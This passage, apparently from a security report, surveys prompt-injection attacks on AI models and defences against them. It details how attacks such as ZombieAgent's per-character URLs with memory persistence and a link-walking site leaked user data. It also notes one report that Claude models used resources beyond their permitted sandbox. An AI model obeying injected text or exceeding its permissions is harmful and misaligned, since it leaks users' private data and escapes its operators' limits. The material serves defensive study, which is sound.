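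Claude often refused when it found an API key in the injected text, until Rehberger surrounded the suspicious code with harmless code. He reported the problem on October 25, and the report was closed an hour later as out of scope. Anthropic said on October 30 that closing it had been a mistake and that such leaks were in scope.

He suggested that the sandbox should allow communication only with the logged-in user's account. Claude could still use the API legitimately, but the attacker's key would be useless. The proxy would have to check the key in each request or replace it with the user's own, because both accounts use the same domain and a domain check alone can't tell them apart.

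TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk after PromptArmor's report and was updating Cowork's virtual machine. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes another 2026 attack that used the Files API, this time to steal conversations from a basic Claude session without connectors. *The Read-Only Lie*, by the blogger dyb, lists later restrictions on the API among Anthropic's fixes but doesn't explain how they work.

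### ZombieAgent and the choice of address

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, so it could open an address only exactly as it had received it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the security firm got around this rule by providing a separate page for each character, and one for spaces, so that ChatGPT could spell out the data by opening the pages in sequence.

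The attacker emailed the pages' addresses to the user. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, it read the email, found the private information, and opened the addresses that spelled it out one character at a time, so a nine-character name took nine requests. ChatGPT never broke the rule against changing addresses, because it opened each one exactly as the attacker had written it.

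Radware also made a numbered copy of each address for every position in the text. The attacker can use the numbers to put the characters in order even if the requests arrive out of order, and repeated characters no longer cause problems because each one has its own address. Spelling out ten characters takes 36 × 10 = 360 addresses for letters and digits, plus a few more for spaces.

OpenAI also barred ChatGPT from opening an attacker's addresses from its memory and from using memory after a connector in the same chat. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and then a connector. A shared file made ChatGPT save an instruction to read a particular email before answering any message. ChatGPT consulted its memory, then used the Gmail connector to open the email, which contained the attacker's addresses. The theft could therefore continue in later chats even though the user had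 shared the file only once.

Radware reported the attack on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Under the crawler rule OpenAI described in January 2026, ChatGPT would automatically open such addresses only if they were already public. An attacker could try to publish the pages first and wait for the crawler. Embrace The Red suggests blocking repeat visits to the same address within a session. This would hinder an attacker with only 36 pages, but it wouldn't stop one who had published Radware's numbered set, because those addresses never repeat.

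### The gap in Anthropic's fetch rule

Anthropic's tool for opening web pages had a similar rule. According to Willison, in *Claude API*, when the tool appeared in September 2025, Claude could not compose its own addresses and could open only those that the user had supplied or that had come from earlier searches and fetches. Claude could therefore follow links on a page it had already opened, even if an attacker had written the page.

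Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had used those links to extract a user's name, employer and home city from Claude's memory. Paul built a website for a fictional coffee shop, with instructions for Claude to identify its user by navigating through an alphabetical directory, one letter at a time. Each page linked to the next set of letters, so the site could create new addresses as Claude went. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the address would have seen nothing odd.

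Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. A choice among 27 equally likely options carries log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. dyb estimates that the attack took about 30 choices, or roughly 143 bits. This is far less than a file upload would carry, but it was enough for the name, employer and city.

A limit on the number of fetches would reduce the leak without preventing it. Five fetches, each from a choice of 27 links, allow 27⁵, or about 14 million, possible sequences. That is enough to identify any six-digit login code, if the model can do the encoding.

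Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it removed the tool's ability to follow links on pages it had fetched. This stopped Paul's attack, but it also stopped Claude from using the tool to read through a multi-page manual unless a search or the user supplies each address. dyb proposes letting Claude follow links only on domains that the user has named in the conversation. That would restore most of the lost function, but it would not stop an attack if the user had named the attacker's site.

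Products built on Anthropic's tool may have another gap. Willison pointed out in 2025 that the tool accepted any address in a "user message", and that many applications put text from emails or documents into those messages. An attacker's address could then count as one the user had supplied. Developers can restrict the tool to particular domains, which is safer if none of those domains can receive data for an attacker.

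### What a rule has to cover

| Attack | What the rule allowed | What the attacker controlled |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Images from Microsoft Teams domains | The server that received the forwarded request |
| Claude Cowork | Requests to Anthropic's API | The account that received the file |
| ZombieAgent | Addresses exactly as ChatGPT had received them | The meaning of each address |
| Paul's attack on Claude | Links on pages that Claude had already opened | The links on each page and their meaning |

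A list of allowed domains is enough only if an attacker can't receive data through any of them. For services with many customers, the rule also has to specify the account. If the assistant may choose which of several addresses to open, the rule has to limit who can supply those addresses, because an attacker who supplies them can learn something from the assistant's choice.

The rule also has to apply to every request. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported an attack called Reprompt on Microsoft's consumer Copilot. It worked partly because a safeguard against leaks checked only the first request. Researchers told Copilot to do everything twice, and the second request went through. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which didn't affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

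How much a strict rule hinders people depends on their work. The finance manager could edit her report with no network access and draw the chart with software already in the sandbox, but a developer would soon need a package that isn't there. Anthropic advises cautious organisations to start with the network off, then permit package managers, and add particular domains only when the work requires them. This is sensible, but the Cowork attack shows that an administrator should read the whole list of permitted domains, including the vendor's own, before allowing package managers.

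A company could also keep its own copies of approved packages, so that code in the sandbox never contacts a public server for them. It would have to keep the copies up to date and stop sandboxes from writing to the server that holds them. Otherwise, attackers could use that server to pass data between accounts, as they could with the package server inside ChatGPT.

For coding agents that need wider access, Willison recommends using credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker might still steal a key, but couldn't use it to access the company's live systems or run up an unlimited bill.

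## Can the assistant be made to resist injected instructions?

Approval prompts and network limits take effect after the model has followed the hidden text. If the finance manager's assistant had treated the supplier's passage as text to tidy up and ignored its instruction, there would have been no request to block. AI companies now train their models to ignore such instructions, and the best models resist far more attacks than they did a year ago, but none is immune. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Some researchers therefore design the surrounding software on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions.

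### Training a model to rank instructions

The usual training method teaches the model an instruction hierarchy. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) gives the order of priority as the developer's standing instructions, then the user's, then text from tools and outside sources. The model trains on many examples in which a low-ranking source contradicts a higher one, such as when a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward the inbox. The training rewards the answer the model would have given without the injected instruction. The model can still use the email as information.

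Two research methods, StruQ and SecAlign, make the ranking clearer. StruQ separates the request from the data with reserved markers, and removes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't fake the boundary. It also trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that do the user's task over answers that obey the attacker, using pairs of answers to the same poisoned input. According to Maloyan and Namiot, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against StruQ, and SecAlign cut the rate from 96% to 2%. However, their survey gives inconsistent totals elsewhere (42 attack techniques in one place and 31 in another), and these success rates depend on how strong the tested attacks were.

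A ranking also depends on the software labelling each source correctly, which is a particular problem in an editor because people paste text. If the finance manager copies the supplier's section into the chat, the hidden passage arrives inside her own message, with her rank. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, says they may see the model follow instructions in text a user pasted, and advises them to mark pasted text in user messages. An editor can often do this because it can detect pasting, but it can't determine whether the user wrote the pasted text herself in another window.

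### Screening what the model reads and does

Vendors also add protections around the trained model. Microsoft uses spotlighting along with a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Spotlighting marks untrusted text throughout so that the model can recognise it, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character. A detector is a separate model that reads incoming text and flags anything that looks like an injection. Other classifiers, like the one that replaced most approval prompts in Claude Code, check what the assistant is about to do.

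The benefit of such layers varies a great deal. Anthropic tested its browser assistant against an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach when an attempt fails, and allowed it 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, while its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, the improved safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 2.0%. They removed most of the difference between the two models, so for that product they mattered more than the choice of model.

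Detectors can also raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because nearly all documents are harmless. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. It would flag about 100 clean documents for every injection it caught. A person who has seen a hundred false alarms probably won't look hard at the next warning. If the editor blocks flagged files automatically, it interrupts the work of everyone using the clean ones. A vendor can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but attackers can then more easily find wording that gets through.

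### Results on recent models

AI companies often publish the results of injection tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. The results below cover models released in 2026. All were, or appear to have been, measured without the extra safeguards that a finished product might add.

| Model | Test | Attacker | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Adaptive | 200 | 0% |
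| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating software through its screen | Adaptive | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating software through its screen | Adaptive | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark | Prepared attacks | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark | Prepared attacks | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | IPI benchmark | Prepared attacks | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | IPI benchmark | Prepared attacks | 15 | 20.0% |

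VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 results, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the others. IPI stands for indirect prompt injection. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen control, with 1,130 attacks chosen to work widely. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly.

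The figures for Meta's and OpenAI's models therefore come from a competitor that helped build the test. The gap is a factor of eight or ten, so I don't expect bias alone to explain it, but Anthropic may have trained against similar attacks more than its rivals did. The comparison omits Google's newest models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

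An assistant's resistance also depends on how it reaches its material. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in the coding test but failed often when it worked from screenshots. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October. Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's larger models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of its results on screen control. An assistant that receives a document as text is probably safer than one that operates the editor through the screen.

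In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. But if 2% of such scenarios had a weakness, a sample of 129 would still miss all of them about 7% of the time (0.98¹²⁹ ≈ 0.07). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so these results don't cover its latest models.

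### Why the number of attempts matters

A low success rate per attempt can still give an attacker good odds over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 1%, a developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in 10,000.

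Real attempts aren't independent, as a comparison with measured results shows:

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | About 3% | 2.0% |

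The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If the model reliably recognises a certain trick, the hundredth version of it will probably fail for the same reason as the first. The formula overstates the danger of simply repeating an attack, but it is broadly right that more attempts make success more likely. Opus 4.5 resisted 95% of single attempts, but only 37% of attackers who had a hundred attempts.

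An attacker can make those hundred attempts without the victim seeing them. They can subscribe to the same assistant, plant instructions in their own documents, and rewrite the instructions until one version works. They then send that version to the victim once. The vendor might notice the tests in its records, but the victim's employer can't.

An attacker can also use the same document against many people. If 1,000 people give a poisoned template to an assistant that fails 0.2% of the time, the expected number of successful attacks is two. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those assistants can reach.

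### What happens when attackers adapt

Developers have often tested a new defence on a fixed list of attacks, most of them written before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence before choosing an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences using attacks designed with knowledge of each defence. The defences included training methods such as StruQ, prompting methods such as spotlighting, and several detectors.

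In the automated attacks, a program wrote several versions of an injection, ran them against the defended model, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best ones to write the next batch. Depending on the defence, the program improved its attacks through reinforcement learning, a search in which another language model rewrote them, or calculations on the target model's internal values. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although rates close to zero had originally been reported for most of them. The researchers also ran a contest with about 500 people, who beat every defence they faced.

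These results don't mean that nine in ten attacks would succeed against a current product, because the researchers gave their attackers many tries and, for some methods, access to a model's internals, which an outsider doesn't have for Claude or ChatGPT. They also tested defences mostly one at a time, whereas vendors combine them. But the study shows that results from fixed attacks, including the 2% figures for StruQ and SecAlign, are weak evidence that a defence works. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly found that defences could look strong until the attacks adapted to them.

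When Fu and colleagues tested Codex and Claude Code, simple rewording made blocked attacks work again, which supports the same conclusion. The Opus 5 result of 2.0% comes from prepared attacks, so it probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve against that model. The 0% for Opus 4.6 in coding is better evidence because the attacker in that test adapted. But we can infer little from it about an attacker with 20,000 attempts, or about poisoned rule files like those in AIShellJack, because the assistant is supposed to obey rule files.

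Anthropic says in its documentation for managed agents that the model's behaviour is not a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Exame also reports that Anthropic tested models on routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with no attacker involved. Claude Mythos 5 improperly used resources outside its permitted environment in 25.8% of scenarios, and newer models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. A model that ignored every injection could therefore still exceed its permissions, which is another reason to enforce them in ordinary software.

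### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL is the best-known design intended to stay secure even when the model is fooled. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It develops Willison's 2023 proposal for a system that lets one model use tools and has another read the untrusted text.

Suppose the finance manager writes, "Summarise this report and send the total to the finance service." The report contains the supplier's hidden passage, which now asks for the company's redundancy figures and for a lower total. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

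1. A planning model receives the manager's request and a description of the tools. It doesn't receive the report. It writes a short program: open the report, extract the total, write a summary, send the total to the finance service, and show the summary to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. When it opens the report, it labels the text with its source and with the people who may read it.
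3. A reading model receives the report, including the hidden passage, and a request for the total. It has no tools, and it must return the answer in the form the program specified, in this case a number.
4. The interpreter copies the report's labels to that number. The planning model never sees the number, because its program refers to it only by a name such as "total".
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy says whether the finance service may receive data with those labels, and the interpreter stops the program or asks the manager if it may not.
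6. The reading model writes the summary, again without tools, and the interpreter shows it to the manager.

The hidden passage can completely fool the reading model without gaining control of the program. What the supplier can still achieve depends on the goal:

| The hidden passage asks the assistant to | What happens |
|---|---|
| Send the redundancy figures to the supplier | Nothing, because the program has no such step and the reading model can't make requests |
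| Send the total to a different address | Nothing, because the destination came from the manager's request |
| Report a lower total | This can work, because a false number is still a number |
| Leave late shipments out of the summary | This can work, because the summary is whatever the reading model writes |

The labels matter more when the program itself takes an address or an instruction from the document. If the manager had asked the assistant to send the total "to the address in the report", the supplier would have chosen the destination. The address would be labelled as coming from a file the supplier can edit, and a sensible policy would block its use without the manager's approval.

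When the program combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the sources of both, and only people who may read both may read it. The same intersection of reader sets would have stopped Ann's assistant from copying the issue tracker into the shared plan. CaMeL also records where each value came from, so it can restrict what untrusted data may influence.

A program can reveal a secret through its choices as well as through the data it sends. For example, it might open one web page if a contract is approved and another if it isn't, so anyone who sees which page it opened learns the answer. Paul's coffee-shop site obtained a name in a similar way, from the links that Claude followed. CaMeL has a stricter mode in which actions that depend on such a choice inherit its labels. This closes some of these leaks but makes the policy block more legitimate work, and timing can still leak information.

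### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office-style tasks involving email and files, Slack, travel bookings and banking. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without it. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, because it has to write a program and call a second model.

CaMeL's guarantee covers the actions and data flows that its policies forbid. It doesn't cover false summaries or wrong totals, and it depends on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write for every tool. Cautious policies also require frequent user approval, which brings back approval fatigue.

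The average also doesn't show which tasks fail. CaMeL has trouble when the plan depends on something the assistant hasn't read yet. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", the planning model can't write a program because it isn't allowed to see the list. An ordinary assistant would read the list and do the tasks. AgentDojo contains relatively few requests like this, but they are common in a document editor.

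### Tracking labels without a fixed plan

Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible because the planning model can look at results while it works and decide what to do next. PYMNTS describes it as using information-flow control, which means tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go, to prevent indirect injection deterministically. The software keeps a label on the model's whole context, which becomes untrusted once the model has read something untrusted. After that, the software blocks or checks any important action.

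To avoid this, FIDES can keep an untrusted document in a variable that the planning model doesn't see. The planning model can ask a second model a narrow question about the document, such as whether an invoice is overdue, and accept only "yes" or "no". An attacker may be able to choose the answer, but can't use it to pass a new instruction to the planning model. This works well for sorting invoices but less well for rewriting an essay.

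Fu and colleagues mention two other systems, VIGIL and AttriGuard, that inspect each tool call before it takes effect. AttriGuard checks whether untrusted text caused the call. One way to test this is to rerun the step with that text removed or weakened. If Ann's assistant queries the issue tracker when it can read the contractor's comment, but not when the comment is missing, the comment probably caused the query.

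Knowing what caused an action doesn't settle whether it was legitimate. If the contractor's comment asks the assistant to correct a spelling mistake, the comment causes an edit that Ann wants. Fu and colleagues suggest tying each piece of feedback to the authority of whoever produced it, so that a server could report on its own state but couldn't direct changes to the user's files. They did not build or test such a system. In Ann's plan, the contractor's comments could then lead to edits in the plan but never to a search of the tracker. That would be a good default because it limits the comments to what the contractor could do personally.

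### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule for people who have to configure an assistant and can't rebuild it. Within one session, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the assistant shouldn't work without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C includes any change of state, so the rule also covers attacks that damage data without stealing it.

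Ann could follow the rule in three ways. She could disconnect the tracker and let the assistant work through the contractor's comments (A and C). She could let it use the tracker to update the plan, but keep the comments out of its context (B and C). Or she could let it read both the tracker and the comments and show her a private draft, which she copies into the plan herself (A and B), provided the draft can't load an image from outside. Each is a little inconvenient, but the last may suit her best because she would see the list of security issues before the contractor did.

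Willison objected that the original diagram marked every pair of properties as safe. An assistant that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk" and replied that property B covers access to any system that matters, so an assistant without it should be confined to unimportant systems. The Word worm shows why the distinction is needed. Someone checking the rule could easily have decided that a report based on a public market analysis involved nothing sensitive, but the false figures would still have done damage.

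Another weakness is that the rule applies only within a single session. ZombieAgent stored its instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and the Word worm stored its own in a document, so a session that starts with a fresh context may read the attacker's text again. The rule works only if the software keeps the saved text marked as untrusted across sessions. When a task needs all three properties, the rule relies on human supervision, which has the same problems as approval prompts.

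### Why editing is a hard case

An assistant in an editor usually has all three properties listed in the Rule of Two as soon as it opens a shared document. The text comes from several people, some of it is private, and the assistant's job is to edit it. If the rule were applied strictly, a person would therefore have to supervise nearly every edit.

CaMeL's separation is difficult for a related reason, which is that the document is both the material to work on and a guide to the task, as with the note about converting figures to euros. When the user says "finish this", the assistant has to read the whole draft to know what to do. A planning model that can't see the document can plan little more than "have the reading model finish it", but letting it see the document allows the attacker to influence the plan.

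An editor could still use the separation to control tool calls, which are the most dangerous part. The reading model has no tools, so the editor could let it rewrite the document freely, while only the user's own request could lead to a search, an email or a connector query. Data copied within one document normally keeps the same readers, so most edits would pass the policy. The supplier could still corrupt the report but couldn't make the assistant fetch the redundancy figures from elsewhere. The editor would also have to stop new images and links in the rewritten document from loading.

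Labels are hard to preserve through this kind of work. Suppose Ann wrote nine paragraphs of a plan and the contractor wrote one. If the assistant rewrites the whole document, each new paragraph may draw on any of the old ones, so the software has to label all ten as partly the contractor's. After a few weeks, everything in the document is untrusted and the labels are no longer useful. Small, targeted edits keep the labels more precise, so full rewrites like those canvas tended to make would work badly with such a system.

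Code poses an extra problem because a program can run long after the assistant has finished. If an untrusted comment influenced one line of a program, the label would have to stay attached to that line in the saved file and in the sandbox that eventually runs it. Ordinary files and programming tools don't carry such labels.

None of the vendors discussed here appears to have announced a document or code editor built on CaMeL or FIDES. Microsoft developed FIDES, but that doesn't mean Copilot in Word uses it. Some products apply a small part of the idea. OpenAI's check on web addresses and Anthropic's limit on which pages Claude may fetch both depend on where an address came from, whatever the model would use it for. Claude Code also keeps tool results away from its automatic reviewer. These rules are easier to add to an existing editor than a new architecture, because the assistant can still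 read the whole document and only certain actions need a trusted source. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) also reports that Anthropic has released an open-source sandbox that security teams can inspect.
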